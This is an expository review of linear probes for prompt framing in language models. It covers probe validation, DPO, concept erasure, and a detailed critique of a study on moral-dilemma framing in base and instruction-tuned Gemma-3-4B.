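# Linear representations of prompt framing in language models, and whether preference tuning removes them

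## Framing, linear probes and what it would mean to remove a direction

A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a choice is worded rather than by its content. Psychologists first described framing effects in people, and large language models show them too. Researchers can measure a model's internal activations directly, so they fit a linear classifier to the activations and test how well it distinguishes one framing from another. They also compare models before and after training on human preferences, mainly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), to find out whether the training removes the framing from the activations or changes only the answers.

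Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, measured how much framing can change behaviour. They gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of the same voting game, in which each player picks A or B. In the first, which puts the player's own survival first, A is safe and B means death if less than half of the people choose it. In the second, which describes what happens to the group, those who chose B die if a majority picks A, and everyone lives if a majority picks B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 70 of 1,640 trials (4.3%) under the first wording and in 1,128 of 1,640 (68.8%) under the second.

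The two prompts are not quite logically equivalent, though Wang and Zhang treat them as if they were. The group wording leaves a tie at exactly half undefined and only implies that A is always safe, so part of the 64.5-point gap may come from some models not drawing that inference. The effect was also uneven. Three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while three DeepSeek models went from 25% to 35%, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.319). In an exploratory split, the rate rose from 0.3% to 25.4% with the model's thinking mode on, and from 5.4% to 81.1% with it off.

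In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described the same options to people either by the lives they would save or by the deaths they would allow. People took the risky option 28% of the time under the first description and 78% under the second. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) repeated the test on GPT-3 and found rates of 45% and 74%. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes framing effects, which shift answers in a predictable direction, from general prompt sensitivity, which makes answers unstable when the wording changes. The predictability of framing effects is a reason to look for a consistent representation of framing inside the model.

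### Reading a framing from the activations

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, so what an early layer contributes can remain available to later ones. The vector has 3,584 entries in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32. Researchers usually take the vector at the last token of the prompt, because each token's vector depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole prompt. We call this vector $h$.

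A linear probe turns $h$ into a probability:

$$p(\text{framing 1}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Logistic regression picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a typical case, trains a probe at every layer of three instruction-tuned models to separate moral prompts with a rule framing from those with a consequence framing. It then converts the weights back to the original units of the activations and scales them to length 1 to get the vector $\hat v$. To choose a layer, it compares $J=(\mu_+-\mu_-)^2/(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)$ on validation data. $J$ is the squared gap between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the sum of their variances.

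Why insist on a linear classifier, when a more flexible one would often score higher? *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual answer, that a linear probe tests for information that is explicit in the activations, while a complex one may do the computing itself. (Whether models really store concepts along straight lines is a separate dispute.)

An even simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations under each framing and take the difference, $\mu_1-\mu_0$. This can differ a good deal from the logistic-regression weights. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain how this happens when two features have directions that are not orthogonal. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unwanted feature to reduce interference. This improves classification, but the probe no longer points in the direction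 the model uses to represent the wanted feature. For true and false statements, they found that the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression and gave directions with more causal influence on the model's output.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, define it for a scoring function $s$ as

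$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr[s(h_+)>s(h_-)]+\tfrac12\Pr[s(h_+)=s(h_-)]$$

with $h_+$ and $h_-$ drawn independently from the two classes. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The measure needs no cut-off between the classes, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC and poor accuracy if its cut-off sits in the wrong place.

### Checks on a probe's score

Suppose a data set holds 500 requests, each in a sympathetic and a condemning version. A random split by row will often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The two versions share most of their words but have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorised the request will wrongly give the test version the training version's label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) shows this effect on a different kind of paired example. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance, under a split by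 row, and 0.56 when both members of each pair stayed on the same side of the split.

Leaks between training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that scored 84.5% on the difference between two replies. Each pair entered the data twice, once as the difference and once as its negation, and a probe of that form that fits one version automatically gets the other right. A companion probe on single replies, with the partners of 74% of its test replies in the training data, scored 21.75%. The remedy in both cases is to split the data by item, keeping all versions of an item together, and to check that no item appears on both sides. Confidence intervals should also account for related data. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) computes them by resampling whole questions,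 since several answers to one question are not independent evidence.

A probe that cleanly separates two framings may have learned only their wording, since the words in a prompt are usually enough to identify its framing. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a classifier given only which of 725 words occurred in a prompt, with no language model involved, recovered the label at an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone reached 0.595. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports the same problem with probes for whether a prompt is a test or ordinary use, where differences of format were enough for nearly 100% accuracy. Probes therefore need to be tested on held-out framings. If the training prompts express sympathy through one set of templates and the test prompts express it in quite different words, a probe that relies on the templates will not find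 them in the test prompts.

The remaining check concerns the probe's own capacity. With 4,096 weights and a few hundred prompts, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training data, including a random one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore proposed training a second probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure:

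$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

For framing, the natural control is to shuffle the framing labels and repeat the whole procedure, which shows what score to expect when there is no framing signal to find. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* reports an AUROC of 0.515 ± 0.046 for its word-based classifier over twenty such shuffles, so a score of 0.55 with the real labels would not have stood out. If the data are paired, the shuffle should swap labels only within pairs. For a difference-of-means direction, this means flipping the sign of each item's difference at random before averaging, which gives $n^{-1}\sum_i s_i(a_i-b_i)$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two versions of item $i$ and $s_i$ is +1 or −1.

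### Acting on a direction

All of this evidence is still correlational. To learn whether the model uses the information the probe detects, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check how the output changes.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, $h'=h+\alpha\hat v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) recounts an early use, in which a shift along the difference between the means for true and false sentences made a model hallucinate less. Projection removal instead subtracts whatever component the activation has along the direction:

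$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Activation patching does not require a direction. The experimenter runs the model on both versions of an item, replaces the corresponding vector in the second run with $h$ from the first, and measures how far the answer moves towards the one the first version produced.

Each method has a weakness. A large $\alpha$ can push activations to values that no prompt would produce. Patching the whole vector carries over every difference between the two prompts, not only the framing. Any removal may damage the model in general, so it needs a control. Belrose and colleagues (2023) give a good example in *LEACE*. They removed linear information about parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. A less careful method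 of erasing the same information raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have overstated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

The layer where probes for a property work best may not be the layer where erasing that property does the most harm. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, an older language model, the harm peaked at layer 11, although probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers.

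### From base model to DPO

The models in these experiments come from different stages of training, and it matters which two stages a study compares. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-3, a base model, became the assistant InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. Human labellers then ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm used 31,000 further prompts to train the SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The steps after SFT are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

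The reinforcement-learning step maximises reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times a measure of how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

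$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. RLHF commonly assumes that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model and no reinforcement learning in it. It is built from a log-ratio $\rho$, which is positive when the model in training finds an answer more likely than the reference model does:

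$$\rho(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss compares the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w)-\rho(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

In these formulas, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\mathcal D$ is the data set of such triples and $\mathbb E$ the average over it. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the probe formula. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the model to its reference. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of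 Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty on drift remains, now acting through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.693$. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times\log 4\approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it would also fall if both answers became less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one fell by a larger factor. The gradient gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Every term in the loss concerns the probability of an answer, so there is no direct incentive to erase a direction from the activations.

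To isolate the effect of DPO, a study has to compare an SFT checkpoint with the DPO checkpoint trained from it. Differences between a base model and a finished chat model also reflect SFT and any other changes the developer made.

### Four things "removed" can mean

If a probe finds a framing direction in a model before preference tuning, a later report that the direction is gone could mean four things. The framing may have been erased, so that even a new probe trained on the tuned model performs at chance. The direction may have moved, so that the old probe fails but a new one succeeds. The separation may have shrunk, leaving the two groups of activations closer together relative to their spread. Or the framing may be as decodable as before but have no effect on the model's answer.

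A model with only two activation entries, $h=(h_1,h_2)$, is enough to distinguish these. Prompts with a sympathetic framing have mean activation $(2,0)$ and prompts with a condemning framing have mean $(-2,0)$, with independent normal scatter of standard deviation 1 in each entry. The old probe scores a prompt by $h_1$. The readout direction, which decides between "Yes" and "No", is $(0.5,0.5)$, so the log-odds of "Yes" are $0.5h_1+0.5h_2$. These are +1 at the sympathetic mean (a 73% chance of "Yes") and −1 at the condemning mean (27%). Suppose tuning moves the two means but leaves the scatter and readout unchanged. For normal scores with this scatter, AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/\sqrt2)$, where the gap is the distance between the means along the probe's unit direction and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

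| State of the model | Sympathetic mean | Condemning mean | Old probe, AUROC | Fresh probe, AUROC | Gap in log-odds of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.998 | 0.998 | 2 |
| Erased | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moved | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0.5 | 0.998 | 2 |
| Shrunk | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.5 |
| Unused | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) | 0.998 | above 0.999 | 0 |

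With the old probe alone, you can't distinguish "erased" from "moved", although in the moved case the framing sways the answer exactly as much as before. Measuring only behaviour leaves "erased" and "unused" indistinguishable. In the unused case, the framing is slightly easier to read than before tuning because it has gained a second component, which cancels the first at the readout.

Projection removal can mislead here too. Removing the old direction $(1,0)$ from the unused model changes the means to $(0,-2)$ and $(0,2)$. A fresh probe still scores 0.998, but the log-odds are now −1 for the sympathetic framing and +1 for the condemning one. The intervention has created a framing effect, with the sign reversed, in a model that had none. A researcher who saw the answers change might well conclude that the tuned model had been relying on the framing.

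The old probe can also fail because its cut-off is in the wrong place. If tuning shifts both groups by the same amount, to $(5,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the old probe's AUROC stays at 0.998, but its accuracy drops from about 98% to 58% because its cut-off is still at zero. Judged by accuracy alone, this would look like a change in the direction.

### The condition for erasure

"Erased" has an exact criterion. Belrose and colleagues call data linearly guarded when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. (A convex loss, such as that of logistic regression, is one whose curve never bends downwards.) They proved that data are linearly guarded if and only if the class means are equal.

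By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average convex loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean prediction. For a linear predictor, the mean prediction is the prediction at the mean activation, so if the classes share a mean, no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. Conversely, if the means differ, a logistic probe can improve on the best constant prediction. When the probe makes that prediction with all weights at zero, the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is $-p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$, where $p$ is the share of class 1. This gradient is nonzero, so a small step along the difference of means lowers the loss.

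By this criterion, removing the component along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ guards the data because it makes the means equal. Removing the component along a logistic regression's weight vector may leave the means unequal, since that vector can point in a different direction from $\mu_1-\mu_0$. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

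This makes erasure a strict standard for preference tuning to meet, because the two means must be equal in every one of several thousand entries. Shrinking the gap by a factor of a hundred is not enough. In the two-dimensional model, means of $(0.01,0)$ and $(-0.01,0)$ do not meet the standard, but they give an AUROC of only 0.506, and it would take roughly 21,000 test prompts per framing to put that score two standard errors above chance. A probe that finds nothing in a few hundred prompts therefore does not show that the means are equal. Auditing an eraser on the data used to fit it does not help, as He and colleagues point out, because a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on that data by construction.

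The criterion is lenient in other respects. It covers only convex losses, which excludes AUROC and accuracy. For example, suppose one group always scores 0, while the other scores −1 90% of the time and +9 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the first outranks the second 90% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers may also succeed where every linear one fails.

The more practical worry is that an attribute erased from the pooled data can remain decodable within subgroups. He and colleagues applied LEACE to image embeddings, which made the overall means for a sensitive attribute coincide on the fitting data. In all four vision models they tested on face images, the attribute remained decodable among images with the same task label. The same could happen with framing. If the sympathetic mean is $(2,0)$ and the condemning mean $(-2,0)$ for requests about theft, and the reverse for requests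 about lying, then with equal numbers of each the pooled means are both $(0,0)$. A fresh probe on the pooled prompts falls to chance, while a separate probe for either topic scores 0.998.

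## Moral framing in Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning

Google DeepMind's open model Gemma-3-4B comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. In *Decoded but Unused*, an ICML workshop paper, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) gave both versions the same moral dilemmas, told sympathetically or condemningly. A probe could distinguish the two framings in either version, but the framing had a large effect on the tuned model's verdicts and none on the base model's. They conclude that instruction tuning leaves the representation of framing in place and changes how the model uses it. That would mean tuning introduces the framing's effect on verdicts rather than removing it.

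The measured contrast is large, but its interpretation is less certain. The two versions of a story often differ in what happened as well as in how it is told, and the base model may not have been answering the question.

### The dilemmas and the central contrast

Half of the 100 dilemmas come from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*. Each has three versions, 400 to 900 characters long: one sympathetic to the person who acts, one condemning and one abstract. The model is asked whether the actions are justified.

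A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one token over the other. Konrad and colleagues take the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" at the end of each prompt. The shift for dilemma $i$ is the sympathetic version's value minus the condemning version's:

$$\Delta_i=\big[\text{logit(Yes)}-\text{logit(No)}\big]_{i,\,\text{sym}}-\big[\text{logit(Yes)}-\text{logit(No)}\big]_{i,\,\text{cond}}$$

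They also trained a logistic-regression probe at each of the 34 layers to separate sympathetic from condemning texts using the last token's activations. The probes' training data excluded every version of the test dilemma.

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |
| Mean shift in logits (95% interval) | +0.04 (−0.09 to 0.16) | +12.18 (9.48 to 14.82) |
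| Share of dilemmas with a positive shift | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Cosine between framing direction and readout, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The probes did almost equally well on the two models, classifying 184 of 200 texts correctly in the base model (0.92) and 193 in the tuned model (0.965 before rounding). The models' answers differed much more. In the base model, the sympathetic telling raised the odds of "Yes" by about 4%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.52). In the tuned model, the shift was 12.18 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by almost 200,000.

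A few very large shifts pull that mean up. The median is 6.83, which multiplies the odds by about 900. A shift can also be large without changing the answer, since a move from −15 to −5 is ten logits but the answer is "No" both times. But the tuned model's average score was about −12 for the condemning versions, −8 for the abstract ones and +0.10 for the sympathetic ones, where 0 means even odds. So the model's default was "No", and sympathetic framing brought it to about even odds on average.

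### What the cosine measures

To turn activations into logits, the model multiplies the last layer's normalised vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector per token. The readout for this question is therefore the vector for "Yes" minus the vector for "No". Konrad and colleagues compare it with the difference between the mean activations under the two framings, $\bar S_\ell$ and $\bar C_\ell$, at layer $\ell$:

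$$\rho(\ell)=\frac{\delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell)\cdot\delta_{\text{judge}}}{\lVert\delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell)\rVert\,\lVert\delta_{\text{judge}}\rVert},\qquad \delta_{\text{frame}}(\ell)=\bar S_\ell-\bar C_\ell,\quad \delta_{\text{judge}}=W_U[\text{Yes}]-W_U[\text{No}]$$

If the activations at layer $\ell$ went straight to the output, and if we ignore normalisation, the framing would change the Yes/No gap by $\lVert\delta_{\text{frame}}\rVert\lVert\delta_{\text{judge}}\rVert\,\rho$. When $\rho=0$, the framing would not change the answer, even if the two framings were far enough apart for a probe to separate them easily. This was the case in the "unused" state of the two-dimensional model, where the framing difference was $(4,-4)$ and the readout was $(0.5,0.5)$, which gives a cosine of 0.

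A cosine of 0.31 is an angle of 72 degrees, which may not look like much alignment. But activations in Gemma-3-4B have 2,560 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The tuned model's value is some fifteen times that, and the base model's about twice. The tuned model's cosine stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, climbs to 0.307 at layer 25 and then falls off. The base model's never exceeds 0.052. (The paper's headline ratio of 8.4 between the two models at layer 25 divides by a number close to noise, so its exact size means little.)

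The paper checks this alignment in two ways. One replaces "Yes" and "No" with other word pairs. In the tuned model, the highest cosine at any layer averaged 0.16 over nine evaluative pairs and 0.04 over five neutral ones such as "cat" and "dog". The base model's averages were 0.04 and 0.03. The claim that the framing direction aligns with every evaluative pair is slightly overstated, because "justified" and "unjustified", the pair closest to the question, reached only 0.07, compared with 0.05 for "north" and "south".

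The other check used 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. Their cosine at layer 25 was 0.022, and −0.007 when the moral question followed the description. That question, which asks whether the actions described are justified, doesn't suit a description of the weather, but the result suggests that the alignment at layer 25 is not a response to positive wording in general.

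The cosine $\rho$ can't establish by itself that tuning connected an existing representation to the answer, because it rises whether the framing direction turns towards the readout or the readout turns towards the framing direction. Konrad and colleagues decline to compare directions across the two models, arguing that checkpoints have arbitrarily rotated coordinate systems. That is a good reason for models trained separately from scratch, but the tuned Gemma started from the base model's weights, so testing the base model's probe on the tuned model would have been informative. Probes trained separately on each model show that framing is decodable in both, but the abstract's claim that the tuned model uses the "same representation" is an assumption.

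### Interventions in the tuned model

The causal tests begin with activation patching at layer 20. The researchers swapped the last token's activation between the two versions of a dilemma and calculated how much of the difference in the Yes/No gap this recovered:

$$R=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupt}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupt}}$$

Here "corrupt" is the gap for the prompt that receives the activation, and "clean" is the gap for the prompt that supplies it. A value of 1 means the answer moved all the way to the clean value. Because $R$ becomes unstable when the two gaps are nearly equal, the authors kept only the 83 dilemmas where the gaps differed by at least 2 logits. Putting the condemning activation into the sympathetic prompt recovered 0.885 of the difference, and the reverse patch recovered 0.521. The authors attribute the asymmetry to the model's default tendency to condemn, which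 a condemning patch reinforces.

These figures depend a good deal on the cut-off. Requiring a difference of at least 4 logits leaves 65 dilemmas and lowers the recoveries to 0.787 and 0.234. If the recoveries are plain averages, the 18 dilemmas excluded by the stricter cut-off averaged about 1.2 and 1.6, so the patch overshot on average in those dilemmas and inflated the original figures.

The patching result also means that a low cosine between the framing direction and the readout at a middle layer is weak evidence that a model ignores the framing. At layer 20 the two are still almost orthogonal, yet the activation there contains much of the information that determines the answer. Later layers evidently convert this information into a form the readout can use.

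Konrad and colleagues next looked for the components that perform this translation. Each layer of Gemma-3-4B has eight attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. For each head, they took the difference between its average outputs under the two framings and projected it onto the readout. The strongest heads were in layers 23 and 24, just before the cosine peaks. Replacing the outputs of the ten heads with the largest positive projections with their averages over the data set cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten heads with negative projections raised it to 14.65.

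As a control, the authors replaced ten random sets of ten other heads with the same distribution over layers. This changed the shift by +0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so the effect of the selected heads is 7.8 standard deviations from the control mean. That figure probably overstates the case. If the selected heads all lie in layers 23 to 25, as the authors describe them, only 14 other heads remain in those layers, so any two control sets share at least six heads and the ten controls are far from independent. Still, the loss of 7.14 logits from replacing the selected heads is much larger than the changes in the controls.

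The last intervention tests how many dimensions the effect depends on. The authors computed the difference between the sympathetic and condemning activations for each dilemma, then found the four leading principal components of these differences, the directions that account for most of the variation. They removed those four dimensions from the activations and measured what fraction of the shift disappeared.

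| Removed from the activations | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout direction only | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Four framing dimensions | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Four framing dimensions, made orthogonal to the readout | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Four random dimensions (highest of 20 draws) | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

At layer 20, removing the readout direction reduces the shift no more than removing the most damaging random subspace, while removing the framing dimensions eliminates most of it. By layer 28, removing the readout direction alone eliminates 81% of the shift. This is good evidence that something separates the two sets of texts in a few dimensions and reaches the readout only in later layers, but we can't identify it from the random controls. The experiment used the same 100 dilemmas to choose the heads and dimensions and to test them, so the percentages may be lower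 on new material.

*Shingeki no Features*, an earlier write-up by the same group, suggests that the framing direction itself plays a weaker role. It used 40 of the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas on Gemma 3 4B and found a similar pattern, with framing orthogonal to judgement in 65% of the layers and partly aligned with it at layer 23. But steering along the mean framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap in judgement. The later paper reports the cosine for this kind of vector but doesn't repeat the steering test.

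Patching may recover much more of the gap than steering because it gives each prompt the activation from that dilemma's own counterpart, whereas steering adds the same average vector to every prompt. If each pair of stories differs in its own way, averaging over pairs will lose much of what changes the verdict. A badly chosen layer or strength could also make steering fail. The write-up's conclusion is that the causal mechanism is distributed and can't be reduced to a single direction.

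### What the other tuned models replicate

Konrad and colleagues measured the shift in ten tuned models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including the tuned Gemma-3-4B, and it was positive in all ten. The last column below divides each mean shift by the standard deviation across dilemmas, calculated from the published confidence interval.

| Tuned model | Mean shift (logits) | Share positive | Shift ÷ standard deviation |
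|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +13.75 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +7.89 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | +12.18 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +15.33 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.60 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +7.30 | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +12.90 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +17.71 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +5.46 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | +17.75 | 0.91 | 1.3 |

Model size has no consistent effect. The raw shift grows with size in the Qwen family but shrinks in the Gemma 2 family. The authors call Llama an outlier because its shift is much smaller than the others, although its highest cosine, 0.249, is comparable to Gemma-3-4B's. They suggest that later layers amplify the framing less in Llama. A simpler explanation, based on the last column, is that Llama's logits vary less. Relative to that variation, its shift equals Gemma-3-12B's.

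The cosine result also replicated, with a peak above 0.20 in all ten models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the paper also compares evaluative with neutral word pairs and reports ratios of 3.74 and 4.09, close to Gemma-3-4B's 4.09. The patching, the head and subspace removals, and the comparison with a base model were done only on Gemma-3-4B. The replication therefore supports the claim that tuned models respond to these framings, but the evidence that tuning created the response comes from one pair of models. Google also released a base version of Gemma-3-12B, and the paper's main experiments take about three hours on a single GPU, so adding a second pair would have taken little compute.

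Every model answered only one question, whether the actions were justified. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that a model's expressed moral stance can follow the polarity of the sentence rather than the substance of the situation. The paired design cancels any constant preference for "Yes" or "No", but it doesn't show that the models would give consistent verdicts if asked whether the actions were wrong. If their verdicts were consistent, the shift should reverse sign under that question.

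### What the probe reads

A change in the answer counts as a framing effect only if the facts stay the same, and in the paper's own worked examples they change. One example concerns the Rumbling, a mass killing in *Attack on Titan*. In the sympathetic version, the perpetrator explains that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people and that he found no other way. In the condemning version, a refugee boy describes how he and his family died. The versions differ in information as well as narrator, since only the first includes the threat of extermination against the perpetrator's people.

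The other example changes even the act being judged. In *Game of Thrones*, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his courage, while the condemning version describes how the family he served used a man who could neither understand nor refuse. In the question of whether "these actions" are justified, the phrase refers to Hodor's sacrifice in the first version and to the family's conduct in the second, so it would be consistent to answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other.

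So a probe that separates the two sets could be responding to the narrator, the presence of victims, the choice of words or the likely verdict. Its accuracy was at least 0.85 at every layer of both models, including the first, where the last token's representation can contain little more than information about the preceding words. A classifier given only word counts might do just as well, as one did on the prompts in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, but Konrad and colleagues report no such baseline. Their cross-validation holds out whole dilemmas but not styles of telling them, so it does not test whether a probe transfers to new wordings. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for five ethical frameworks in six models and found that they depended partly on surface features of the benchmark templates.

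One of the controls for wording is a set of ten dilemmas that holds register, length and emotional vocabulary fixed. In the tuned model, this set gives a shift of +10.78, positive in every case. The answers therefore still change when these aspects of style don't, but 20 texts are too few to say much about a probe. The earlier write-up gives a better idea of how much style contributes, since its probes peaked at 80% after a control for writing style. This is well above chance (p < 0.001) and well below 97%, though the two figures come from different data.

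A second control replaces the names in 40 dilemmas with neutral labels, so that the model can't rely on what it has learned about the characters. The shift was +6.19, compared with +8.96 for the same dilemmas with names. Most of the effect therefore remains without the names, though some of it may come from knowledge of the two series. The reported probe accuracy for this set is 0.992. That matches 119 correct answers out of 120 but no possible score out of 80, so the probe was probably also classifying the abstract versions, which is an easier task.

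Framing also overlaps completely with the intended verdict. The sympathetic versions defend the act and the condemning ones attack it, so a representation of "this was justified" would separate the two groups just as well as a representation of sympathy would. *Rule vs. Consequence* dealt with a similar problem by crossing the style of moral reasoning with the polarity of the judgement, which gives four groups instead of two. The equivalent here would include sympathetic accounts of people who did something plainly wrong.

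Some of the dilemmas come close to this by accident. The tuned model's shift was negative in 17 of the 100, and in 15 of those the sympathetic version is a wrongdoer's own account, such as an abusive parent's or an executioner's. Without these 15, the mean shift rises to +15.22, and 98% of the remaining shifts are positive. The authors conclude that the model's response depends on the depicted act, not the narrator's stance. That seems right, but it is in tension with their main claim. If the verdict depends on the depicted act, and the two versions can depict different acts, then much of the +12.18 may be a reasonable response to content.

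### Was the base model answering the question?

*Decoded but Unused* states in its abstract that framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgement. The interventions don't support this directly, because they all target the tuned model. The base model has almost no difference between framings for a patch to recover. The evidence for the claim is the shift of +0.04, which could mean either that framing doesn't affect the base model's judgement or that the model's Yes/No gap doesn't express a judgement at all.

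The confidence intervals support the second reading. An interval from −0.09 to 0.16 over 100 dilemmas implies that the base model's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.6 logits, compared with about 14 for the tuned model. Replacing a killer's defence with a dead child's testimony barely changed the base model's Yes/No gap. A compressed scale can't fully explain the missing effect, because the mean shift is close to zero even relative to this small spread (0.06 standard deviations, against 0.9 after tuning). But a model trained only to continue text doesn't necessarily treat the end of the prompt as the point to give a verdict.

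*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports the same difficulty with Gemma 4 12B. Its reference texts were 2.32 to 2.71 scale points apart in the tuned model's ratings but only 0.45 to 0.50 apart in the base model's. The paper describes its preregistered comparison of the two models as uninformative. The dilemma experiment has no such reference texts. The base model's insensitivity to framing would be much more informative if the model also gave sensible answers to simple yes/no questions in the same format.

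Such a test would also rule out a technical fault that the authors describe. The standard way of loading Gemma-3-4B can silently fill the output matrix with random numbers, which makes the cosines look like noise at every layer. They used a custom loader for all their models to avoid this, and there is no particular reason to think it failed. But the fault would produce the same flat cosine and unresponsive Yes/No gap, so a quick check of the base model's answers would have been worth reporting.

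The two models also differ in prompt format. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the tuned models use special tokens to mark the turns of a conversation, and the base models don't. Identical prompts for both would therefore be in a format that doesn't suit one of them.

Even so, the two groups of texts are decodable in the base model. Other work also suggests that pretraining already produces moral distinctions. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used linear probes to predict how people classify situations across ten moral categories. Base, instruction-tuned and safeguard versions of the same models generally showed similar patterns across layers. However, the signal was weak, with the best model's probes explaining 26% of the variance in the human classifications.

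### Which part of the tuning?

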